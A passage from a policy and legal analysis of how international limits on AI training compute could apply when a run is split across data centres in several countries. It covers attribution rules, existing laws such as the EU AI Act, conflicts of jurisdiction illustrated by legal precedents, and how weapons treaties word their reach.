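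## Training runs split across sites and countries

A limit on training is harder to apply when a run is split across several sites. If a developer divides a run among three countries, the part in each country may be too small to break the limit. A sales ban doesn't have this problem because it applies to the finished model, however many data centers trained it.

Developers often have ordinary reasons to split a run, including the amount of power it needs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much electricity to one site.

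### How several data centers train one model

The usual method, data parallelism, gives each site a copy of the model and a different part of the training data. Each site adjusts its copy's weights to fit its own data. At intervals the sites exchange their changes and combine them, often by averaging, and every copy continues from the result. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 everywhere and three sites move it to 0.53, 0.51 and 0.55. All three copies then continue from the average, 0.53. No part of the finished model comes from one site alone, because every weight reflects the data from all three.

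In conventional training, copies of the model exchange results after every small step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each copy work alone for longer. Kryś and colleagues report that these methods often reduce communication by a factor of up to 500, which might make ordinary internet connections fast enough.

People often confuse distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates distant sites, with decentralised training, in which many people contribute chips and nobody is in central control. No project had fully achieved decentralised training by mid-2025, but it would leave regulators without an obvious developer to regulate.

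### Multi-site runs so far

Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Neither company has published the distances between the sites, according to Kryś and colleagues, so these runs don't show that anyone has trained a frontier model across a border. Equipment makers expect more such runs. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google's Virgo network is meant to make a whole campus work as one system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing hardware to connect clusters in different regions. Signal delay and congestion still limit long-distance links.

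The published runs that did cross continents were much smaller. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated in 2024, has 10 billion parameters and learned from about a trillion tokens (fragments of words). A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about one 1,700th of 10^26. The largest run of this kind published since appears to be Covenant-72B, from 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP by the same estimate, still about 200 times too small to reach the limit.

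Google DeepMind published a method called Decoupled DiLoCo in April 2026 and used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The sites don't wait for one another, so a failure at one doesn't have to stop the rest. The method is meant to cope with broken hardware, but it also means that a state that shuts down one site may not stop the run. Nobody has shown publicly that such low-communication methods work for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but researchers expect distributed training to weaken rules based on the size of a cluster.

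### Three states, each below the limit

Suppose the developer in N splits its 2 × 10^26 FLOP training run among clusters in states A, B and C. A's cluster does 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, B's does 0.7 × 10^26 and C's does 0.5 × 10^26. All three states forbid training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

None of the three states has a case if each counts only the computation at its own site, but all three do if each counts all the computation used to train the model, because that total is twice the limit. The outcome depends on whether "training run" in their laws means the work done in one place or the work that produces one model.

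The second meaning is closer to ordinary usage, and A can adopt it without regulating computation in B and C. A can forbid only the work on its own territory and treat the foreign work as a fact that makes the local part unlawful. Similarly, under many tax treaties, a country exempts a resident's foreign income but still counts it when setting the tax rate on the rest.

At a steady pace, the total passes 10^26 operations on day 45. By then A's cluster has done 0.4 × 10^26, B's 0.35 × 10^26 and C's 0.25 × 10^26, so each host would have to act when its own site had done less than half the limit.

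### Four rules of attribution

Drafters could assign the run in at least four ways. The table shows who would be responsible under each, and which members would have to act if some of the states stayed out of the agreement.

| Rule | Responsible state | Members that must act if only N is outside | Members that must act if N and A are outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | None | None | None |
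| Site with the largest share | A | A | None |
| Place of direction | N | None | None |
| Any state where part of the run occurs | A, B and C | A, B and C | B and C |

Counting the compute at each site separately is the easiest rule to administer, since every host can use its own records. But the total compute allowed then grows with the number of countries. If three states each allow just under 10^26 FLOP, a developer could split a run across them and train a model with almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

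The largest-share rule avoids duplication by choosing A, which hosts 40% of the run. But A can't know that it has the largest share without figures from B and C, and the country with the largest share may change if the developer moves work during the run. A also can't stop the run alone. If it shuts down its site on day 45 and the other two continue at the same pace, they add 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP and the model ends at 1.6 × 10^26. And if A is outside the agreement, B and C have no duty to act even though they host 60% of the run.

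A rule based on the place of direction puts a training run in one country, however many sites it uses. EU data protection law has a similar rule for companies that operate in several EU countries. The regulator where the company has its main establishment leads the case and consults the others. That works because every EU country applies the same law. In the example, the rule would place the run in N, where the engineers direct it, but N has made no commitment to stop it. A fully decentralised run would be an even harder case for this rule, because it might have no place of direction.

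Under the last rule, every state that hosts part of the run is responsible and counts the total for the whole run. Criminal law often works this way. Section 9 of the German Criminal Code, for example, treats an offence as committed both where the offender acted and where the result occurred. The judges in the *Lotus* case accepted a similar idea when they let Turkey prosecute over negligence on a French ship.

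This rule gives members the most leverage when some states stay out. If B and C refuse to host their parts, A's cluster alone would need about 112 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and much longer to finish the run. The developer might find replacements for B and C in other non-member states, so the rule is more likely to delay the run than to prevent it.

It is also the broadest of the four. A country whose cluster did a thousandth of the work would be responsible for the whole run, and a carelessly worded draft might even include a country that only stored a checkpoint. Drafters could count only computation and set a minimum share, but the minimum would have to be low. Otherwise, a run split into many small parts would again have no responsible state.

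### The BlackBerry case

American judges faced a similar problem when NTP, a patent-holding company in Virginia, sued Research In Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, for patent infringement over its wireless email service. Messages between American users passed through a relay in Canada. US patent law forbids using someone else's invention "within the United States", and Research In Motion argued that this didn't cover its service because the relay was in Canada.

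In *NTP v Research In Motion* (2005), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that people use a patented system where they control it as a whole and benefit from it. BlackBerry customers sent and received messages in the United States, so they used the system there, even though its relay was in Canada. The court applied a different test to patented methods, holding that a method is used within the United States only if every step takes place there. The relay's step took place in Canada, so there was no infringing use of NTP's methods. The court's first opinion, in December 2004, had not distinguished systems from methods, and the court replaced it after a rehearing.

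The three linked clusters look like a system. Engineers in N control them and the developer in N gets the weights, so the court's test for systems points to N. The training looks more like a method. Only some of its steps take place in each of A, B and C, so under the test for methods it takes place in none of them. The same gap appears when each state counts only its own site.

The case is a weak precedent for a training limit, because the court was interpreting a patent statute, not deciding how far a state may regulate. But it shows the danger of forbidding an activity "within" a state without saying what happens when only part of it is there. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that a company could export the unassembled parts of a patented shrimp-cleaning machine, because nobody had made the whole machine in the United States. Congress closed that gap in 1984 by making it an infringement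 to supply the parts for assembly abroad. A treaty could similarly forbid contributing to a run whose total computation exceeds the limit.

### How existing laws add up computation

The EU's AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the cumulative computation used to train a model. Its preamble mentions pre-training (the main stage of training), fine-tuning, and the generation of artificial training data. The work at all three sites therefore counts towards one total, and C's share alone would be five times the threshold.

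The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size hardly matters for a model 20 times over the threshold, but a treaty would need greater precision near its limit. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a run estimated at 0.8 × 10^26 could actually have used 1.04 × 10^26.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. Suppose three separate companies trained the example model in turn. The company in B adds 0.7 to the original 0.8, well over a third, so it becomes a provider. The company in C then adds 0.5 to the total of 1.5, exactly a third, so it does not. This test determines who has legal duties, but earlier computation still counts toward the total.

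California's SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original run together with that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, so a developer can't restart the count by calling the last stage a new project. The law is less clear about a chain of companies, because it refers to modifications that "the developer" makes to an earlier model. If two companies in different countries modify a model one after the other, a court might have to decide whether the second must count the first's work as well as its own and the original run.

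The November 2026 US rule, by contrast, limits computing speed, so it has to add up the computing power of sites that are available at the same time. It counts what restricted companies can use at one data center or across "linked data centers". As quoted by National Law Review, this includes "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", so two sites can be counted together even if they are on different campuses or in different countries.

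If N were on the US list, the example run would exceed the threshold without adding the sites together. Dividing the cluster's 1,013 million TPP in the same proportions gives about 405 million in A, 355 million in B and 253 million in C, and C's share alone is 21 times the threshold of 12 million. The provision matters for smaller sites. A restricted company with 8 million TPP at each of two linked data centers would be over the threshold, although neither site would be by itself.

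Law firms paraphrase the definition differently. Morrison Foerster says linked sites share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data as a unified whole, while Katten uses *or* instead of *and*. Sites that train one model share a workload and keep exchanging updates to the same weights, so they easily fit Katten's version. An operator could argue that its sites don't fit Morrison Foerster's version because each kept its own part of the data, so they never balanced workloads. Holland & Knight describes linked sites as a single pooled resource, which fits a split training run fairly well.

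The provision is easiest to apply when one company operates all the sites and can see every contract. If unrelated companies operate them, each company's duty depends on what it knows about the others. It is unclear how to count a linked group with one site in the United States, where the provision doesn't seem to apply.

### What each state would need to know

B can learn from its provider how many chips the customer rented and for how long. At the chips' rated speed, the contracts in the example allow about 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP in A, 1.7 × 10^26 in B and 1.2 × 10^26 in C. All three exceed 10^26, so every host has a reason to question the customer before the run starts, even though the work later done at each site stays below the limit.

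To prove that the whole run breaks the limit, B would need four things from A and C:

- The customer's ultimate parent, because the developer may have signed through a different subsidiary in each country.
- The computation done so far and the amount still under contract.
- Evidence that the sites are training the same model and not three separate ones.
- The history of any weights the customer brought with it, including the computation already spent on them.

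Governments can't get all of this from providers' current records. Ansari points out that each provider has data only on its own customers, and that existing compute thresholds rely on figures the developers report themselves. The third of the four items is the hardest to obtain, because a provider normally can't see the model. The obvious source would be a declaration from the developer, which could be checked against traffic records.

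A treaty could copy a procedure that tax authorities already use. Multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million report their income, taxes and activities for each country, usually to the tax authority where the parent company is based. That authority then sends the report to tax authorities in other countries. Under a treaty, a developer could file one report for each model, listing every site and the computation done there, and the authority receiving it could send it to every country hosting a site.

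In the example, the parent company is in N, which is outside the agreement and might collect nothing. Members could instead make the report a condition of renting a large cluster, so the developer would have to give it to B before B's provider switched on the machines. Providers would probably object that the report reveals commercial secrets, so members could limit it to totals, dates and locations, and leave out the code and data.

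Missing records from one state don't always prevent a case. If A refuses to share anything, B and C can still add their figures together to reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough for a case. If B is the only member, it can prove just 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP from its own records and depends on the developer's declaration for the rest.

### Registries, lower limits and inspections

Several proposals would give governments better records. In one that Ansari describes, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. If the warning came at a quarter of the threshold, A's provider would send one on day 28, B's on day 32 and C's on day 45. If the states shared the warnings immediately, regulators would have almost two weeks between the second warning and the day the customer's total passed 10^26 FLOP.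 Ansari considers such checks fairly simple for one provider but difficult to coordinate between providers.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a stricter system, in which states move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centers. If distributed training made smaller clusters dangerous, governments could lower the size threshold or cap the total memory of clusters that remain unmonitored. A lower threshold would cover more of the chips that could contribute to a split run, but it would also cover universities and ordinary businesses, and Barnett accepts that tracking would become harder and more intrusive. The draft treaty behind the plan would also restrict research into distributed training. Companies would have a strong reason to oppose this, because they are pursuing that research to get around power shortages.

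Because many data centers can work together on one training run, Scher and Thiergart would track what the chips at each site are used for. Each site would keep a register of its chips' activity, and inspectors would verify enough of it to show that the remaining chip-hours couldn't add up to a prohibited run. How much can be left unverified depends on the number of sites. If 0.1 × 10^26 FLOP is unaccounted for at a single data center, there is little cause for concern, but the same gap at each of 20 data centers adds up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the whole example run. Inspectors therefore need one account covering all the sites, so the states have to pool their registers.

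Inspectors could check a register by rerunning samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips, so that the chips could still run models for users but couldn't efficiently take part in a larger training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the machines. Devices that count operations on the chip itself are more ambitious and further off; Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely.

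Inspectors would still need the consent of every host, and A could refuse while B and C cooperated. Members would then have to rely on controlling new chips before they reach A. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant because low-communication training changes how developers use chips but not how many they need. The developer in N still needs about 64,000 H100s for 90 days. A supplier that keeps one account for each ultimate customer can add up the deliveries to A, B and C.

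## When host-state and provider-state law conflict

On day 30 of the example run, when the developer has used about two-thirds of the permitted computation, P's government orders its cloud company to stop serving the developer. The next morning, H's government orders the local subsidiary, which owns the chips and signed the contract, to continue. Both governments have valid claims, and international law has no general rule about which takes precedence. The company's managers have about two weeks before the run passes 10^26 FLOP.

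### Overlap and true conflict

A true conflict exists only when obeying one state's law means breaking the other's. Two states can regulate the same cluster without such a conflict. For example, if the provider's state requires the provider to keep customer records and the host state requires it to report its electricity use, the provider can do both.

The US Supreme Court applied this test in *Hartford Fire Insurance v California* (1993). London reinsurers argued that British law permitted the agreements for which American plaintiffs were suing them. The Court found no true conflict, by five votes to four, because British law didn't require the agreements and the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by not making them.

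In the example, the answer depends on what H has done:

| H's position | Can the provider obey both states? |
|---|---|
| No rule on training | Yes, by stopping |
| A law permitting runs of any size | Yes, by stopping |
| A law requiring 30 days' notice before disconnecting a customer | Not until day 60, two weeks after the run passes the limit |
| An order to keep serving | No |

A host state that merely tolerates large training runs doesn't create a true conflict. It would have to compel someone to continue a run, and few governments have an obvious reason to do that for a foreign developer.

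The contract is a more likely source of conflict. If the subsidiary disconnects the developer early, the developer can ask a court in H to order the subsidiary to perform the contract. A careful provider would include a clause letting it suspend service whenever P's law requires, which removes the conflict unless H's courts refuse to apply the clause.

The two orders in the example are addressed to different companies. The parent can obey P by cutting off access from its own offices, and the subsidiary can truthfully tell H that it did everything it could, though H is unlikely to be satisfied.

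### The pipeline dispute of 1982

In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its ban on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. It wanted to delay a gas pipeline from Siberia to western Europe after Poland imposed martial law. European governments wanted the gas and the equipment orders, so they compelled companies on their territory to deliver.

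Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid four companies from complying with the American ban. France requisitioned three finished compressors from Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, and they left Le Havre by ship in late August. The US responded by cutting Dresser France off from American goods and technology. The parent company also reportedly blocked the subsidiary's access to engineering data on a computer in Pittsburgh.

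Sensor Nederland, the company in the Hague judgment, was in a similar position. Its French customer had ordered geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union. The court had ruled out nationality as a basis for the American ban. It also didn't accept that the sale threatened US security or affected American territory directly enough to justify the ban, so the ban did not excuse breaking the contract.

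The host states prevailed over goods that were already in their territory. But a compressor keeps working without its maker's cooperation, while a rented cluster may depend on the parent company's login system. If it does, a court in the host state can order the subsidiary to perform and still fail to get the run restarted. If the subsidiary can operate the cluster alone, the provider state is as unable to stop the run as the US was to stop the compressors at Le Havre.

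No court settled the dispute between the governments. President Reagan lifted the restrictions in November 1982 and announced that the allies had agreed to study tighter controls on trade with the Soviet Union. France denied joining any such agreement.

### Comity and foreign compulsion

Comity is one of two main ways courts reduce conflicts between states' laws. It means giving weight to another state's laws and interests out of respect rather than obligation. Section 403 of the Restatement (Third) makes this a test of reasonableness. A court considers, among other things, how closely the activity is linked to each state, how important the regulation is, what the parties could reasonably expect, and how strongly the other state objects.

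The test doesn't produce a clear answer in the example, because H has the building and the chips, while P has the parent company and a treaty obligation. The result also depends on which state's court applies the test. In *Laker Airways v Sabena* (1984), in which British and American judges had issued opposing orders about the same lawsuit, a US federal appeals court reviewed earlier American decisions that weighed interests this way. It found none in which a court had declined jurisdiction when the US had more than a trivial interest. Judges in P and H would probably each uphold their own state's order.

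The other tool is the defence of foreign compulsion, which excuses someone for breaking one state's law because another state made them do it. Under section 441 of the Restatement (Third), a state generally may not forbid a person to do something in another state that the other state's law requires. Read literally, this favours H's law for anything the subsidiary does in H. It helps the parent much less, because nothing in H's law requires the parent's staff in P to keep the developer's account open. Under the Restatement (Fourth), the court has discretion over whether to allow the defence, and the company should be able to show that it faces severe penalties for disobeying the foreign law and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

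In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, and China's commerce ministry told the court that Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate. The buyers won a jury verdict in 2013, which led to a judgment of about $147 million. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that American judges should treat a foreign government's statement about its own law with respect but needn't accept it as conclusive. In 2021 an appeals court decided that the companies couldn't have obeyed both Chinese and American law, and ordered the case dismissed on grounds of comity.

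A treaty on training should probably limit this defence, because H could quickly write a similar letter for its subsidiary, and a provider might even ask for one. Members could allow the defence only if the provider reported H's order immediately and did not place the controls in H in order to be compelled.

### Microsoft's servers in Dublin

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the US but withheld the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. Its staff could retrieve them from the US without help from anyone in Ireland, so the dispute was about legal authority rather than access. Microsoft argued that the government should ask Ireland for help under a treaty between the two countries. Ireland told the court that it would consider such a request quickly.

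An appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016, holding that Congress hadn't given these warrants any effect abroad. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The act requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The Court then dismissed the case as moot.

The US CLOUD Act includes a narrow form of comity. A provider has 14 days to challenge an order if it believes the customer is a foreigner living abroad and that disclosure could break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge then weighs the two states' interests, the customer's location and nationality, and the penalties the provider could face. To qualify, a government needs a data-access agreement with the US. The United Kingdom's came into force in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Providers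 can still raise conflicts with other countries' laws under older, less certain case law.

Members of an agreement on training could copy this approach and let providers challenge an order only on the basis of another member's law, which would give H a small extra reason to join. Under the act, a provider that challenges an order must preserve the data but needn't hand it over until the judge decides. The drafters would have to reverse this and require a cloud company to pause the cluster during its challenge, because otherwise the example run would probably pass the limit before the hearing. The developer would lose rent and time during the pause but not the work already done, since it could resume from a checkpoint.

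### Nayara Energy's email

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in Gujarat, India, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns just over 49% of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft, an American company, had cut it off from its own data, for which it had paid, although neither American nor Indian law required this. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July and the case ended without a ruling.

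The Nayara dispute was probably not a true conflict between EU and Indian law, because no Indian authority had ordered Microsoft to keep serving Nayara. EU sanctions cover business done even partly in the EU, where Microsoft has large operations. Microsoft seems to have acted on a cautious reading of the sanctions and then changed its mind, perhaps because of the lawsuit.

The provider cut off the customer before any judge had heard from it, and did so under the law of a place that was home to neither of them. Even a temporary cut-off can delay a training run. If the provider in the example disconnects the developer on day 30 and reconnects it eight days later, as Microsoft did with Nayara, the run passes 10^26 FLOP on day 53 instead of day 45, which would give P and H eight more days to negotiate.

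Incidents like this also encourage customers to look for providers that can't cut them off. In April 2025, before the Nayara dispute, Microsoft had promised European customers to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use to continue the service if it lost. If P's company made those promises in H, P would find it much harder to stop a run from a distance.

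### Laws that forbid obedience

A blocking statute forbids people to comply with certain foreign laws. It can turn an overlap between two states' laws into a true conflict, usually on purpose. The EU's blocking statute dates from 1996 and covers listed American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. European companies may not comply with the listed laws without the Commission's permission, and European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on them. Anyone who suffers a loss because of those laws can sue for compensation.

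In the leading case on the EU's blocking statute, Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank, after the US restored sanctions on Iran in November 2018. Telekom's parent group made about half its revenue in the US. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may normally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company did so to comply with the American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. National courts must also consider whether forcing the company to continue would cause it disproportionate losses.

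That last condition limits the statute's force in a cloud dispute. A provider with most of its customers in P could argue that keeping one developer in H would ruin it, and P could make that argument credible simply by threatening a large enough penalty.

China adopted broader rules in April 2026. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang signed a decree of 20 articles, which took effect on publication. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* (2026) includes a full, unofficial translation. Under Article 6, officials decide whether a foreign measure is "improper" by considering international law, whether the conduct has an "appropriate connection" with the foreign state, the harm to China, and other factors. The second factor is close to the "genuine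 connection" that customary law requires. In Article 4, China also claims extraterritorial jurisdiction on the same basis.

Once officials have announced that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption, but the text has no similar provision for foreign ones. Anyone in China who suffers a loss because a company complied with the measure can sue that company in a Chinese court. Officials can also list foreign companies that promote or take part in the measure, then freeze their assets in China, fine them or forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) calls this list the Malicious Entity List. Geopolitechs' translation uses "Unreliable Entities", which could be confused with a separate Chinese list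 that has existed since 2020.

China's 2021 blocking rules may fit rented chips better than the new decree does. According to Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction*, they deal with foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese parties from doing normal business with companies in third countries. ByteDance renting chips from a Malaysian operator would be such business. Article 19 of the new decree leaves such cases to existing provisions where there are any.

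China issued its first blocking order under the 2021 rules on 2 May 2026. As Reed Smith explains, the US had sanctioned five Chinese companies over Iranian oil, and China's commerce ministry forbade Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with those sanctions. A similar order about chips would bind ByteDance, which doesn't want to comply with the US rule anyway. It wouldn't directly bind the Malaysian operator, although China could threaten that company's assets, suppliers or customers in China.

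### Reactions to the US rule of November 2026

China objected to the US rule on remote access the day after its announcement. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the US persisted. The ministry also asked for talks. China doesn't appear to have issued a blocking order against the rule so far.

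The threat is credible because China had retaliated over other American measures in August. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) describes tighter controls on exports of drone parts to the US, a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers, and countermeasures against six US entities. These measures directly targeted American interests, and none of them would make it easier for a Malaysian data center to keep a Chinese customer.

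Host governments mostly accepted the rule. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Johari, Malaysia's trade minister, said operators should comply with it. He also wanted the US to explain how it would treat services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government would notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. In May 2024, Malaysia's home minister had told visiting American officials that the country recognised only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council. Malaysia can probably distinguish the two cases, since a licence for American chips isn't formally a sanction, but its dependence on those chips is a simpler explanation for why it accepted the rule.

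CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said businesses in Singapore should comply with other countries' export controls. But a week later, on 24 November, he said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He said Singapore was instead working on a mechanism that would let the US do its own enforcement.

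The offer matters because American officials can't inspect a data center in Singapore without consent. They have had consent at least once, in June 2025, when BIS checked goods, documents and end-use compliance at Megaspeed, 17 months before blacklisting it, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Wong said his government knew exactly how data centers in Singapore were using their advanced chips. It knew less about chips that companies bought through Singapore and sent elsewhere, as they do with most of them. He also complained that the US had not supplied all the information Singapore had requested about Megaspeed.

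Brazil's government was quieter, and the Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) reported the announcement without a government statement.

None of these host states has ordered an operator to keep serving a Chinese customer, so the US rule has not yet produced a true conflict of the kind in the example. The US has also discouraged resistance. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the possible consequences for a country that tolerates evasion include a downgrade of its export-control status, which could affect its access to other American technology.

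Companies have been at least as cautious as governments. Oracle cancelled its reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, before the rule came out, because American officials had expressed concerns, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. ChinaTalk also cites a Financial Times report that the chipmakers TSMC (Taiwan) and Samsung (South Korea) had begun to pause some shipments to Chinese companies. P may not need to issue a formal order if its companies expect one.

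An operator with one dominant customer has a harder choice. DayOne runs the two largest data centers in Johor that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants. ChinaTalk reports that it gets 69% of its revenue from a single technology company, probably ByteDance. DayOne could lose most of its income if it obeyed the US, and its tenants could lose their future supply of chips if it refused. China also has some influence through GDS's remaining stake in DayOne.

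### Data embassies

A host can avoid a conflict by agreeing in advance that another state's law will govern a facility. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first well-known agreement of this kind in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important state records, such as its population and land registers, in a data center in Luxembourg so that its government can keep working after an invasion or major cyberattack. Luxembourg promised to treat the premises as inviolable, which means its officials may not enter or search them without Estonia's consent. Estonia owns the servers and controls the data.

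A data embassy remains part of the host state's territory, as an ordinary embassy does, although people often describe it as foreign soil. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, embassy staff must respect the host's laws, but the host gives up the power to enforce them inside the building. Luxembourg's data embassy agreement with Estonia borrows from that convention without relying on it, and likewise mainly restricts what Luxembourg's officials can do.

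Bahrain extended the idea to private customers. Under a 2018 decree on cloud services for foreign parties, the law of the customer's home state governs content that the customer stores in a Bahraini data center. In the example, that would be N's law. But the decree deals with access to data, and a court might well decide that it does not cover a limit on computation.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law goes further. The communications regulator published it for consultation in April 2025, and it has apparently not become law. It describes three kinds of data center:

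- A private hub, which a foreign government uses for its own purposes, with immunities that it negotiates with Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub, which a company runs under the law of a foreign state that has made an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- A virtual hub, in which a provider hosts customers' content under the law of a designated foreign state, and Saudi courts help to carry out orders from that state's courts.

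A 2026 World Economic Forum paper discusses the subject. A small state could use a large cluster abroad, with cheaper power than it has at home, and still keep its data under its own law, while the host gets the investment.

An agreement that limits training has different effects depending on which of the two states has joined. Suppose H has joined and N hasn't, and H grants N a private hub with room for 64,000 chips. H has promised to stop runs above the limit on its territory, but it has also promised N not to enter the building. N could carry out an entire run above the limit there. H could cut off the electricity, but that would probably break its agreement with N.

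Members could close this gap without giving up data embassies. A government that wants a backup of its land register needs very few AI chips. A site with one megawatt of power, enough for about 1,000 H100s, would take almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP at the speed assumed for the example. A treaty could let members grant full immunity below that size, as long as inspectors counted linked sites together. The host could check the limit from outside by reading the electricity meter. For larger sites, the immunity could protect the customer's data while allowing inspectors to count the chips and, if necessary, shut them down.

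If P has joined the agreement and H has not, H might still agree that P's law, including the limit on training, governs one large data center that P's company operates. P's inspectors could enter, P's courts could order the operator to stop, and H would promise not to issue conflicting orders. The agreement would then cover the cluster even though H had not joined. This is the better use of the idea, and H might accept it if members refused to supply advanced chips on any other terms.

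It would cover only that one site, so the developer in N could still rent from another data center in H. P would also depend on H to keep its promise for as long as the chips were there. H would still control its police and the power lines, so if it broke its promise on day 30, P could do little to stop it from taking over the building.

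## How treaties word their reach

If H and P had both joined an agreement on training, they could still argue on day 30 about who should deal with the cluster, but they could base their arguments on the agreement's text. An agreement binds the states that join it, not cloud companies or developers, so it needs a jurisdiction clause specifying whose conduct each member must prevent. Most existing models for such a clause come from weapons treaties.

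### Places, people and companies

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extends beyond its members' territory. It requires each member to prohibit and prevent the making and keeping of biological weapons "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere", according to the text reproduced by the University of Oregon.

The last two terms matter for places outside a state's own territory. The American base at Guantánamo Bay, for example, is in Cuba, but a 1903 lease gives the US "complete jurisdiction and control" there, so the US would be responsible for a cluster on the base. The control has to be the state's own, so P doesn't control a cluster in H merely because a company from P runs it.

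The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 adds people. Its Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site prints in full, gives each member three duties:

- It must prohibit people and companies "anywhere on its territory", or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids to members.
- It must not permit such activity in any place under its control.
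- It must extend its criminal law to what its nationals do abroad, but only if they are "natural persons", meaning human beings.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, combines the two approaches. Article I commits each member to "prohibit and prevent" nuclear explosions at any place under its jurisdiction or control. Article III repeats the three duties almost word for word and again leaves out companies acting abroad.

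That omission is a problem for rented computing power. P would have to punish one of its citizens for maintaining the cluster in H, but the third duty wouldn't require P to stop the company that employs them. A member can do more than the treaty requires. For example, Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies abroad to UK-incorporated companies as well as British nationals.

A provider also doesn't train the model. The Chemical Weapons Convention has wording for this kind of case. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* explains that members promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. "Anyone" would include a developer from N, even though N never joined. But "assist" is vague and could extend to the power company that supplies the data center. A training treaty would do better to name renting out chips and operating a cluster as forms of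 assistance.

The table shows how each wording applies to the example if the treaty also forbids assistance and only the state at the top of the column has joined.

| Wording | H | P | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training within its territory | Must stop the run | No duty | Arguable, because the engineers direct the run from N |
| Training in any place under its jurisdiction or control | Must stop the run | No duty, unless P's government controls the site | Arguable, for the same reason |
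| People and companies on its territory | Must stop the subsidiary and its staff | Must stop whatever the parent company does from P | Must stop the developer and its engineers |
| Its citizens anywhere | Must stop its own citizens | Must stop its citizens, including any who work in H | Must stop its own citizens |
| Its citizens and companies anywhere | Also the subsidiary | Also the parent, but perhaps not the subsidiary | Also the developer |

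The wording matters most for P. A duty covering companies on P's territory is enough if the parent company can cut off the developer from within P. Otherwise, the treaty may require P to act only against its own citizens in H, and the subsidiary can replace them.

### Prohibiting and preventing

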